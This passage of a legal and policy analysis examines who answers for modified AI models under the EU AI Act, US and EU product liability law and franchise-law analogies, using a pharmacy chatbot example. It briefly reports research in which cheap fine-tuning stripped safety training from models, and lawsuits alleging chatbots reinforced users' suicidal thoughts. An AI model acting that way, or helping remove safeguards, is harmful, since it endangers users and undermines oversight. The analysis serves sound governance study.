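If a modifier does not know how much compute the developer used and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of the compute at which a model counts as general-purpose, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations. For models with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If the developer in the example did not disclose its compute, the threshold would fall by a factor of about 60, but it would still be about 800 times the compute used for fine-tuning.

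The European Commission (2025) chose a relative threshold so that the rule would treat large and small models alike. Training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed limit would cover modest changes to large models and miss bigger changes to small ones. The Commission also argued that an original developer could not reasonably foresee how a modification on this scale would change systemic risk. It acknowledged that few modifications would meet the threshold at first and called the rule "primarily forward-looking".

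Even when a modifier crosses the threshold and becomes a new provider, its duties are usually light. Its documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the modification. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

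The guidelines also leave some doubt about who the modifier is. When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through an API, the developer or reseller may keep control of the weights. The European Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding which company made the modification. The pharmacy chatbot company, which supplies the data but never holds the weights, might therefore not count as the modifier.

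A company can also become a model's provider without changing the model. If a developer first supplies a model outside the EU and clearly rules out its use in the EU, an integrator that puts the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider instead. The integrator may then have to document how the model was trained, even though it only bought the model.

### Who answers for a small modification?

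Most modifiers fall far below the threshold for taking on the developer's duties. The chatbot company has added new data and perhaps changed the model's behaviour, but the rules for models don't require it to document this. The original developer may know nothing about the change, but Orrick infers that it remains responsible for the modified model, except perhaps where the modifier sells the model under its own name.

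Orrick advises developers to close the gap by contract. They could require customers to report modifications promptly, supply documentation, accept audits and pay any fines that result from the customers' own breaches. This works for a developer with direct customers and strong bargaining power. It is risky for open-weight models, because a developer that adds restrictions to the licence may lose its open-source exemption.

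The guidelines do not specify whether several small modifications count together. The law firm Orrick recommends keeping a running total. CMS, another law firm, advises companies in *General-purpose AI models* to record why their changes fall below the threshold, but neither precaution assesses whether the modified model is safe.

### Is compute the right trigger?

Small amounts of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, reviewed research on models from 2023 and 2024 in which fine-tuning cheaply undid safety training while largely preserving the models' abilities. In some cases, fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data weakened the safeguards by accident. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) documented a model that recommended urgent care 29.0% of the time before fine-tuning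 and 10.8% after. A pharmacy using such a model would want to know about that change even if the fine-tuning took little compute.

Compute is also an uncertain guide to capability. Williams and colleagues cite an analysis of techniques for improving a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Most of them improved test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A modifier might therefore make a model much more capable while staying far below the one-third compute threshold.

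This evidence shows that low compute doesn't prove a modification is safe, but it is much weaker on how often modified models hurt people. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because injuries are hard to trace to a particular modification.

A compute threshold is practical because a company can estimate its compute use before starting work, and a high threshold spares thousands of small firms from legal costs. Lowering the threshold would also achieve less than it seems, because the modifier of a model without systemic risk would mainly have to document its changes and data. Those duties would not require it to restore a lost safeguard.

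Williams and colleagues compare a range of other triggers. The table gives the main ones, with compute for comparison.

| Trigger | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used | Easy to measure | Misses cheap changes that remove safeguards |
| Amount of fine-tuning data | Easy to measure | Misses small but harmful datasets |
| Kind of data, such as material on biological weapons | Targets particular dangers | Hard to separate from ordinary biology |
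| Changes to safety features | Closely related to some risks | Does not show how large the change is |
| Improvement in capability | Closely related to some risks | Requires tests after the modification |

A regulator could also measure how much the modified model's behaviour differs from the original's. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose comparing the two models' abilities across many tasks, or their answers to the same individual questions. Indicators that are easier to measure, such as the amount of data, could replace these tests once researchers had shown that they predict changes in behaviour. The study, which the Commission's research centre published, leaves the threshold to policymakers.

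Measuring how much a model's behaviour has changed is a better test, but an overall score could still mislead. A chatbot might answer 99% of questions as before and give dangerous answers to the rest, while a model trained to write in a pharmacy's house style might differ in every answer and be just as safe. A better trigger for transferring duties would give most weight to a few behaviours the original developer had identified as important for safety, such as refusing to help with weapons or telling people when to see a doctor.

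US state laws on the largest models also rely on compute, but count it differently. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The law applies to a company only if it has used, or intends to use, that much compute itself. Someone modifying the 70-billion-parameter model would need nearly 50 times as much compute to be covered by SB 53 as by the EU guideline. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), its duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which excludes most modifiers, however much compute they use.

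### Regulate the modifier, the developer or neither

Williams and colleagues set out three ways for governments to deal with risky modifications. One is to regulate modifiers directly, for example by making them register, test their models or report incidents. A regulator could then act against a company that removed a safeguard, instead of relying on the developer to notice. The drawback is the number of companies involved. The model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The rules would burden small firms most, and a company with only API access may be unable to find or fix a fault in the underlying model.

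Governments could instead make developers limit the risks from modification. A developer might have to test how easily fine-tuning removes its safeguards, check who its customers are, or cut off customers who train a model on prohibited material. EU rules similarly require sellers of chemicals that can be used to make explosives to check that buyers have a legitimate purpose. This approach involves fewer companies, and many developers already do some of it. But most of these controls are impractical for open-weight models. Developers of hosted models might also ban useful modifications or monitor customers too closely, and no developer can predict every change its customers will make.

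The lightest option is to rely on voluntary guidance and tort law (liability for damages) rather than new regulation. Courts can deal with dangers that no legislator foresaw. However, an injured person may struggle to prove that a particular modification was careless and caused the harm, and case law develops slowly.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for developers and modifiers. Governments that regulate developers should require them to consider how customers might modify their models. Duties on modifiers should come later, if harm continues despite these measures. These duties would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reasons to believe that the modification could create unacceptable risk. Heavy use of compute could be one such reason. The modifier would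 then have to register and show either that it had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the danger.

Starting with developers makes sense, and the economic models of Laufer and colleagues and of Tsoy give it some support, since a moderate standard for developers did not make the final product less safe in either model. But waiting for harm is a poor test if investigators rarely learn whether a model had been modified. At a minimum, regulators would need records of which model a product contains and who has changed it.

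Regulators of medicines and aircraft already treat small changes differently from large ones. In the EU and UK, a drug company only has to notify the regulator of minor changes to an approved medicine, but it needs approval for changes that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness. A company that copies a medicine must show that its version is equivalent to the original. In aviation, a company that fits new wingtips to an existing aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, which requires testing how the wingtips affect the whole aircraft. A fundamental redesign may need a new type certificate.

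Both industries start from a product that a regulator has already approved, so a modifier can show that its version is still as safe. But the EU does not approve general-purpose models before release. Aircraft modifiers are also relatively few and work on machines that inspectors can examine, whereas anyone can copy an open-weight model and change it at home. The useful lesson is to judge a change by its effect on the whole product, because the number of computing operations used to make it is a poor measure of safety.

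The proposal from Williams and colleagues also has a gap. A company that weakens safeguards by accident has not "knowingly" altered them and may have no other reason to suspect a problem, so the rule would miss the accidental damage that their own review describes. Developers could supply a short set of safety tests with each model, which modifiers would have to rerun after fine-tuning. The chatbot company could add questions about children's doses and stop the release if the answers had become worse. These tests would cost far less than a full assessment and would give the company a reason to investigate, regardless of how much compute it used for fine-tuning.

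## Product liability for model makers, product makers and sellers

The AI Act lets regulators fine a provider that breaks its rules, but it does not compensate the patient in case B. The patient would have to seek compensation under product liability law, which makes manufacturers and often sellers pay for injuries from defective products, even if the injured person has no contract with them. Where liability is strict, the claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. US courts developed these rules for physical goods and have only begun to apply them to AI. The EU has rewritten its rules to include software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put them into national law.

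### Parts suppliers in US law

An AI model inside a chatbot resembles a part inside a machine. The main US rule on parts comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. It binds only the courts that adopt it. Under section 5, which The Florida Bar reprints, a company that sells or distributes a part is liable for harm from the finished product in either of these situations:

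- the part is defective in itself, and the defect causes the harm
- the supplier "substantially participates" in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm

The Tennessee Supreme Court, in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), adopted the rule and an official comment that explains substantial participation. Under the comment, a supplier participates substantially if it helps design the finished product or decide which part suits it best. Building a part to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice about the part is not enough. A developer that answers the chatbot company's support questions therefore probably does not participate substantially, but it may if its engineers choose the fine-tuning data and write the chatbot's instructions.

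The rule can protect a supplier even when the finished product kills someone. In a case that reached the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the trial judge found that the maker of a generator's engine had no duty to warn the victims about the generator, because it had made only the engine.

The usual justification is the cost of information. A company that sells a part for hundreds of uses would have to study each one and write a warning for it, which could cost more than the part is worth, while the buyer already knows what it is building. Fischer (2002) observed that the cases "often appear confused and contradictory". For example, courts seldom hold suppliers of raw materials liable, yet a supplier of coffee beans contaminated with arsenic would be liable because the beans were dangerous before anybody roasted them.

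### Is a general-purpose model a neutral part?

According to another comment in the Restatement, a basic raw material such as sand cannot have a defective design. If a builder uses the wrong sand, the builder is at fault. Developers can argue that a general-purpose model is similar. It has thousands of uses, its developer may know nothing about pharmacies, and the integrator chooses the instructions, data and filters.

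The comparison with sand is weak because a developer designs its model's behaviour in detail, often including how it answers medical questions. The model also writes the words that mislead the patient. An engine is a closer comparison, since it also suits many products but can be designed well or badly.

All models make mistakes, and a wrong answer isn't necessarily a defect. Under the Restatement, a claimant who alleges a defective design must normally show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk. The best evidence might be a competing model, or an earlier version of the same one, that handled doses more accurately at similar cost. The developer could reply that the other model was worse at something else.

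In case B, an expert could ask the base model the patient's question without the fine-tuning or the chatbot's instructions. If the model still recommends an adult dose for a child, the fault was in the base model from the start, like the arsenic in the beans. The expert would have to repeat the question many times, because a model can give different answers to the same question. The expert can't run this test if the developer has retired the model and kept no copy.

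If the wrong dose appears only after fine-tuning, the developer can argue that the part it supplied was sound. But Williams and colleagues found research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. A claimant could argue that a model is itself defective if its developer sells it for fine-tuning and ordinary fine-tuning makes it unsafe. This argument is more promising than treating every error as a defect, but the claimant would still need evidence that the developer could have made the safeguards sturdier.

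### Warnings to integrators

A supplier may also owe a warning about dangers that arise when a customer combines its product with something else. In *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered companies that had sold the Navy equipment such as pumps and turbines. The equipment needed asbestos parts to work, the Navy added them later, and two sailors developed cancer. The court held that a manufacturer must warn users if all of these conditions hold:

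- its product requires the added part
- it knows, or has reason to know, that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use
- it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger

The case concerned maritime law, so state courts need not follow it. It would also give the patient in case B only limited help, because a general-purpose model does not require pharmacists' answers or medicine leaflets. The patient's argument would be stronger if the developer had told customers to connect the model to a particular medicines database and had reason to know that the combination produced wrong doses.

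Developers rarely deal with patients directly, so they would rather warn the integrator. The California Supreme Court accepted a defence of this kind in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016). A supplier meets its duty to warn people further down the chain if it warned the intermediary, or sold to one that already knew of the danger, and also actually and reasonably relied on the intermediary to pass the warning on. The supplier in that case had sold asbestos to a large manufacturer and lost, partly because the evidence did not show such reliance.

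A developer that gave the chatbot company test results on children's doses would have a good start on this defence. The defence is harder to establish if the developer sells through a reseller and does not know who the integrator is, or if the integrator is a small start-up with no medical staff. A general notice that the model can make mistakes probably adds little, because every integrator already knows that.

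### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known attempt to apply the component rule to AI is a lawsuit that Megan Garcia filed in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months in intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a companion app run by Character Technologies. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on a language model called LaMDA. After they left, Google supplied their start-up with cloud computing, and in August 2024 it licensed the start-up's model and rehired them in a $2.7 billion deal.

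On 21 May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed the claim against Google to continue, although Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that Google had done anything wrong.

The judge rejected Garcia's broadest argument, that Google had supplied a component even if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the product could not have existed without Google's specialised chips. The judge found that these allegations supported substantial participation by Google. The alleged defect was the model's human-like manner,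 which Garcia blamed for her son's attachment to the chatbots.

The judge's reasoning about the chips is weak. The judge cited an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats together with the carmaker, yet the court did not find substantial participation. A supplier that rents out computing power seems less involved in a product's design than the seat company was. If other courts followed this part of the ruling, cloud companies could be liable for products they did not help design.

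Google also had unusually close ties to Character Technologies. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, called the relationship complex and linked the result partly to the judge's uncertainty about a new technology. Google told Law360 that it did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). A developer that sells the same API access to everyone would have a much better defence.

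The judge also let Garcia claim that Google had aided and abetted the start-up's wrongdoing, which required actual knowledge and substantial help. Garcia relied on internal Google research into the dangers of its models, and on services that Google had tailored to the start-up's needs. The judge contrasted those services with the ones in an earlier Supreme Court case, which Twitter had offered to the general public. By that reasoning, a reseller takes more legal risk if it builds special infrastructure for a customer it knows to be dangerous than if it sells everyone the same access.

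Character Technologies had argued that strict liability covers tangible goods and not software, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The judge let the product claims proceed only insofar as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. That distinction could weaken the patient's claim in case B, because a wrong dose is information. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to a mushroom guide whose readers had eaten poisonous mushrooms and fallen seriously ill. The patient would do better to argue that the chatbot was defective because it never checked the patient's age.

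No higher court reviewed the ruling, and a trial court's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the agreement in principle covered several families' lawsuits.

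In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and put itself up for sale under court supervision. It had been worth more than a billion dollars in 2023, when it still had no revenue, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). A claim against a richer supplier matters much more when the product maker may be unable to pay damages.

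Other lawsuits have continued in 2026, but they do not test the component rule. OpenAI made both the model and the chatbot in these cases, so the courts need not decide what a supplier owes when somebody else builds the product. In February a California court coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced users' delusions or suicidal thoughts, according to the National Law Review. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, the Daily Journal reported in *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss a claim over a mass shooting, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

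### Resellers, brands and the Amazon cases

In US law, a company whose business includes selling a product can generally be strictly liable for defects in it, even if another company made it. Section 5 likewise covers companies that distribute parts. A cloud reseller could therefore be liable for a defective model it did not help train. But many states have laws that protect sellers who did not make the product, often with an exception when the manufacturer is bankrupt or cannot be sued.

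Branding can remove that protection. Under section 14 of the Restatement, a company that sells another's product as its own has the same liability as the manufacturer. An integrator that puts its own name on an unmodified model and sells it as a medical assistant could be liable as though it had trained the model. This seems fair to customers, who may have no way of knowing that another company was involved, but it is harsh on a small integrator that cannot inspect what it has bought.

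Courts disagree about whether companies that arrange a sale without owning the goods are liable for defects. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a laptop battery exploded after a woman bought it from another company through Amazon's website. Amazon had stored the battery, taken her payment and shipped it in Amazon packaging. A California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable, much like a shop. In *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), another California appeals court extended this reasoning to a hoverboard that the outside seller had shipped itself.

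The supreme courts of Ohio and Texas reached the opposite result under their own states' laws. In the Texas case, a toddler had swallowed a battery from a remote control. The court ruled in 2021 that Amazon was not a seller because it had never held title to the remote, even though Amazon had stored and shipped it.

A cloud platform that runs a model on its own servers and bills for each request looks a lot like Amazon in *Bolger*. A gateway that only passes requests along is closer to Amazon in *Loomis*. The California judges reasoned partly that Amazon could press its suppliers to make safer products. A large cloud platform can put the same pressure on a model developer, but a small gateway probably can't. The Texas test fits hosted models badly because nobody in the chain transfers ownership of a copy. A court might also find that API access is a service, in which case strict product liability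 might not apply.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

In the EU, Directive 2024/2853 imposes liability regardless of fault and covers AI and other software, as Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*. The software can run in the cloud or on a device. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Only individuals can claim, so a pharmacy chain cannot use the directive to recover lost sales.

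The maker of a finished product is liable for its defects. A component maker is also liable if a defect in its component made the product defective. Components include software and digital services that a product needs to work. A hosted model fits that description whether a court calls it a product or a service. The component maker has a defence if the defect came from the finished product's design or the product maker's instructions, which gives a result similar to the one in section 5.

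Liability can continue after the sale. A manufacturer normally escapes if the defect probably did not exist when it supplied the product. That defence is not available if the defect came from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification that was still within the manufacturer's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, and it also covers changes by others that the manufacturer authorised. (Whether the manufacturer must warn customers or recall the product is a separate matter.)

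A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it takes on a manufacturer's liability, which may be important for fine-tuning. A change can be substantial if it creates a new hazard or increases the risk in a way the original manufacturer had not foreseen, however little computing power it took. But if the developer itself sells the fine-tuning service, a patient could argue that the developer authorised the change and remains liable as well. Merely making modification technically possible would probably not be enough, so a developer of open weights has a better argument against liability than one that charges for fine-tuning on its own servers. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for that product.

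The directive also gives claimants somebody to sue inside the EU. If the developer is based elsewhere, its importer or authorised representative can be liable. If no such company can be identified, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. As in the US, a company that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on a product is liable as one. A cloud reseller might be an importer or a distributor, depending on how it and the developer arrange their European sales.

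When several companies are liable for the same harm, they are jointly and severally liable, so the patient can collect the whole sum from any one of them. That company must then seek contributions from the others. The patient therefore does not have to prove what share of the fault lay in the base model.

The patient must still prove a defect and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence in an understandable form. If technical complexity makes a defect, a causal link or both excessively difficult to prove, courts can also presume them if the patient shows they are likely. A patient who cannot explain how a neural network arrived at a dose may need that presumption.

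The rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so a chatbot that went on sale earlier normally falls under the older rules. By August 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished changing their laws, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The law firm sorted the other member states like this:

| Progress by August 2026 | Member states |
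|---|---|
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were the furthest along of the states with draft laws and were on course to adopt them in the autumn. A delay can hurt claimants because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company.

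National laws will also differ in ways that affect AI. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. Germany is keeping that defence, but Reed Smith expects Finland to keep excluding it. A developer surprised by its model's behaviour might therefore escape liability in Germany but not in Finland. Denmark plans to keep a rule that once the victim has proved the defect, the damage and the link between them, a distributor must prove that it did not make the product dangerous.

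### Who would pay in case B?

The answer depends on where the fault lies. The table covers a chatbot that is new enough for the EU directive to apply and that a US court would accept as a product.

| Cause of the wrong dose | US, where courts follow section 5 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| The base model gives the wrong dose even without fine-tuning | Chatbot company and developer; perhaps the reseller | Chatbot company and developer, each for the full amount |
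| The fault appears only after fine-tuning | Chatbot company; the developer if it helped to design the product, or if the model was defective because ordinary fine-tuning made it unsafe | Chatbot company; perhaps the developer if it sold the fine-tuning service |
| The model is sound, but the chatbot never asks the patient's age | Chatbot company; the developer only if it took a substantial part in the design | Chatbot company |

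The pharmacy chain can also face product liability if it presents the chatbot as its own product. It could also be liable for negligence, for example if it ignored earlier complaints about doses.

In the US, the patient has to find out which row applies before knowing whether the developer is worth suing. The EU has the same problem, but its presumptions and disclosure rules reduce it. In the third row, neither system makes the developer pay, so this row is the worst for the patient if the chatbot company has no money or insurance. Joint and several liability helps only when more than one company is liable.

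### Indemnities and liability caps

Companies can decide by contract which of them finally bears the cost. An indemnity is a promise to repay another company's losses, and a liability cap limits what one company can recover from the other. Neither binds the patient, who did not sign the contract. The EU directive also forbids companies from using a contract to limit their liability to the injured person, so a disclaimer in the chatbot's terms of use would not limit the patient's claim either.

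Suppose the patient's damages are €600,000, the developer and chatbot company are both liable, and a court would split the loss equally between them. The patient receives the full amount under every contract in the table, but the companies end up paying very different shares.

| Contract between the companies | Developer finally pays | Chatbot company finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant terms | €300,000 | €300,000 |
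| Cap of €20,000 on what the developer owes the chatbot company, which has paid the patient | €20,000 | €580,000 |
| Full indemnity from the chatbot company to the developer | €0 | €600,000 |
| The same indemnity, but the chatbot company has only €50,000 | €550,000 | €50,000 |

The cap can undo much of the intended effect of joint liability. A developer that expects to pay €20,000 has little reason to spend more than that on preventing the accident, just as the developer in the earlier worked example did nothing when it paid only half the loss. The indemnity has a similar effect as long as the chatbot company can pay. A developer that insists on an indemnity should therefore check whether the chatbot company is insured, which would also help patients.

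In its one concession to small software firms, the directive lets a company that builds their software into its product agree by contract not to seek repayment from them if the software proves defective. The rule covers firms that were small when they supplied the software, which under the EU's usual definition means fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets. The patient can still sue them. The rule would help a small modifier that sold a fine-tuned model to a large product maker, but it would not help the chatbot company when a large developer imposes the cap.

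### US federal proposals

The US Congress has not passed a general AI liability law. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express promises, and strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects. Its definition of a developer covers anyone who designs, produces or substantially modifies an AI system, which would probably include both the model's developer and the chatbot company.

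The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, including for use by others. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the claim against the deployer, as long as the developer was before the court and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or out of the court's reach, the deployer could be liable in its place and then seek repayment. A cloud reseller might well count as a deployer and benefit from the dismissal rule.

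The substitution would protect a patient from a bankrupt or foreign developer. In case B, however, the chatbot company is more likely to run out of money, and no clause makes a solvent supplier stand in for it. The wording on shared fault is also confusing. Each company "may be held jointly and severally liable" for the portion of harm it caused, although joint and several liability normally means liability for the whole.

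The bill goes further than the EU directive on contracts. It would make a contract term between a developer and a deployer unenforceable if the term unreasonably limited liability for harm from the system. A court would have to decide what is unreasonable, but the €20,000 cap in the example could be challenged.

The bill gained cosponsors in March 2026, including Peter Welch and Angus King, according to PolicyRisk, but was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee in June. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have since introduced a narrower bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Under Hawley's plan, AI companies would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm urged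 Congress to adopt strict liability for developers instead, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

In the House, Democrat Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing their own bills on AI testing and company liability (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026). Until one of these bills becomes law, a US patient's claim will depend largely on the state and on how its courts treat software, parts and sellers.

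## What franchise law shows about control and liability

Product liability depends on a defect in something a company supplied. A developer could also face a claim for an integrator's carelessness, even if the model had no defect. This is called vicarious liability, where one party must pay for another's wrongdoing. The usual case is an employer who must pay when an employee injures somebody at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The Wisconsin Supreme Court gave two modern reasons for this in *Kerl v. Dennis Rasmussen, Inc.* (2004). Employers who expect to pay will make their staff take care, and they can usually afford the damages better than the employee can. The first reason applies only if the employer controls how the employee does the job.

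Franchising is a closer comparison than employment, because an integrator is not a developer's employee. A franchisor such as McDonald's lets an independent business, the franchisee, use its name and methods for a fee. The franchisor sets detailed rules, inspects the premises and can expel a franchisee that breaks the rules, although some laws limit that power. AI developers also write rules for integrators and resellers, look for breaches and close accounts. Courts have spent decades deciding when this sort of oversight makes a franchisor liable for what its franchisees do.

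### Control over the conduct that caused the harm

In 1999 Harvey Pierce, a jail inmate on work release, walked out of his job at an Arby's in Madison, Wisconsin. He crossed the street to a Wal-Mart car park and shot his former girlfriend, Robin Kerl, and her fiancé, David Jones, before killing himself. Jones died, and Kerl was permanently disabled. Kerl and Jones's estate sued the franchisee for supervising Pierce carelessly, and argued that Arby's, the franchisor, was vicariously liable.

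Arby's had a lot of power over the restaurant. The franchisee had to follow Arby's manual strictly and buy from approved suppliers. Arby's could inspect the premises, test the food and end the licence if the franchisee did not correct a breach within ten days. The court still ruled for Arby's. It held that a franchisor is vicariously liable only if it controls, or has the right to control, the daily operation of the specific part of the business that caused the harm. Here that part was the supervision of staff, which the licence left to the franchisee. Arby's right to end the licence did not allow it to manage the staff itself.

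The court worried that if ordinary standards counted as control, franchisors would almost always be exposed to claims over their franchisees' wrongs. It also thought that liability would improve safety less in franchising than in employment, because a franchisor that doesn't supervise a restaurant day to day has few chances to prevent an accident there.

The California Supreme Court decided a harder case in *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014). Taylor Patterson alleged that an assistant manager had sexually harassed her at a franchised pizza store. When Domino's area representative heard about it, she told the store's owner, Daniel Poff, "You've got to get rid of this guy." Patterson argued that this showed Domino's was in charge of the staff.

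The court disagreed, four to three. It required a general right of control over matters such as hiring, supervision, discipline and dismissal. Poff had hired Patterson, written his own harassment policy and suspended the manager pending an investigation, all without asking Domino's. The majority treated the representative's remark as advice.

The dissenting judges thought a jury should decide. Poff had earlier fired another manager after strong hints that he would be in trouble if he didn't, and he testified that franchisees who ignored the representative were soon out of business. In the dissenters' view, a company that can force a franchisee to fire someone controls that person's job, whatever the contract says.

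A developer could easily end up in the same position if it told the chatbot company to block a particular pharmacy or lose access to the model. The majority might treat this as enforcing a standard, since the chatbot company would still decide what to do. The dissenters would look at whether the company had any real choice. *Patterson* concerned employment, but a California appeals court has since used its framework to reject a claim over a franchisee's work for customers, according to Buchalter's *Franchise Frontlines* (2025).

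### When detailed rules become control

Joni Miller bit into a sapphire while eating a Big Mac at a franchised restaurant in Oregon. In *Miller v. McDonald's Corp* (Warren, 1997), a state appeals court let her claim against McDonald's continue, without deciding whether the company was liable. The franchise agreement set standards for the food and also required the franchisee to use McDonald's precise methods of handling and preparing it. McDonald's enforced those methods through inspections and the threat of cancellation. Because Miller blamed food handling for her injury, a jury could find that McDonald's controlled the relevant part of the business.

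Warren contrasted this with an Alabama case in which Shell had required a petrol station to do mechanical work in a "workmanlike manner" but had not specified how. By analogy, a developer sets a standard if it forbids unsafe medical advice, but prescribes a method if it requires the chatbot to ask for the patient's age and weight before recommending a dose. The second rule would probably protect patients better, but it also gives their lawyers a stronger argument that the developer was in control.

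Whether a franchisor is liable for an accident involving a franchisee's driver can depend heavily on the state, as two lawsuits against Domino's show. In each, a motorcyclist sued the company after a collision with a driver delivering pizzas for a franchisee. In the Oregon case, Domino's had rules for drivers on seat belts, mobile phones, radar detectors and checks of driving records. Wollheim (2009), in *Viado v. Domino's Pizza, LLC*, accepted that a jury could find that Domino's generally controlled the franchisee's daily operations. But Oregon law also required a link between that control and the specific conduct behind the claim, and Domino's won.

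A Pennsylvania jury held Domino's liable for $2.1 million, and a nine-judge state appeals panel upheld the verdict, with one dissent, in *Coryell v. Morris* (Bowes, 2025). Domino's had issued 50 pages of operating standards, which covered details such as the length of employees' fingernails and the cash that drivers could carry. Bowes wrote that the standards left the franchisee "practically no discretion" over daily operations, and that Pennsylvania does not require a franchisor to have controlled the specific conduct to be liable. Domino's has asked the state's supreme court to hear an appeal, and the International Franchise Association and U.S. Chamber of Commerce support it in their *Proposed Brief of Amici Curiae*.

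The Wisconsin rule is the better model for AI. A developer's rules on weapons or spam are little evidence of whether it could have prevented a wrong dose. The Pennsylvania approach would count all of the developer's rules together, so each added safety rule could increase its exposure to unrelated claims.

### Apparent agency

A franchisor can be liable for harm caused by a franchisee it does not actually control if it makes the franchisee look like part of its own business. Under this doctrine, called apparent agency, the injured person must show that the franchisor presented the franchisee as its agent and that this led them to justifiably rely on the franchisee's care or skill.

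Miller made this argument too. She had gone to the Tigard restaurant because she trusted McDonald's, and she saw only McDonald's signs, uniforms and menus. The franchisee's staff testified that a sign near the counter named the owners. McDonald's replied that Miller had to show she believed the corporation itself ran the restaurants she had visited. Warren rejected this because it expected the public to know too much about franchising, especially when McDonald's worked hard to make all its restaurants look the same. Other courts have been less sympathetic. The Alabama judges in the Shell case thought everyone knew that independent dealers ran petrol stations under oil companies' logos.

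The injured person must also have believed that the better-known company provided the service itself. Willamette University (2012) describes an Oregon case in which a surgeon leased his office from a spinal centre whose name was on the building. His patient, left disabled by surgery, sued the centre. To succeed, the patient would have had to reasonably believe that the centre provided medical care rather than just housing independent doctors.

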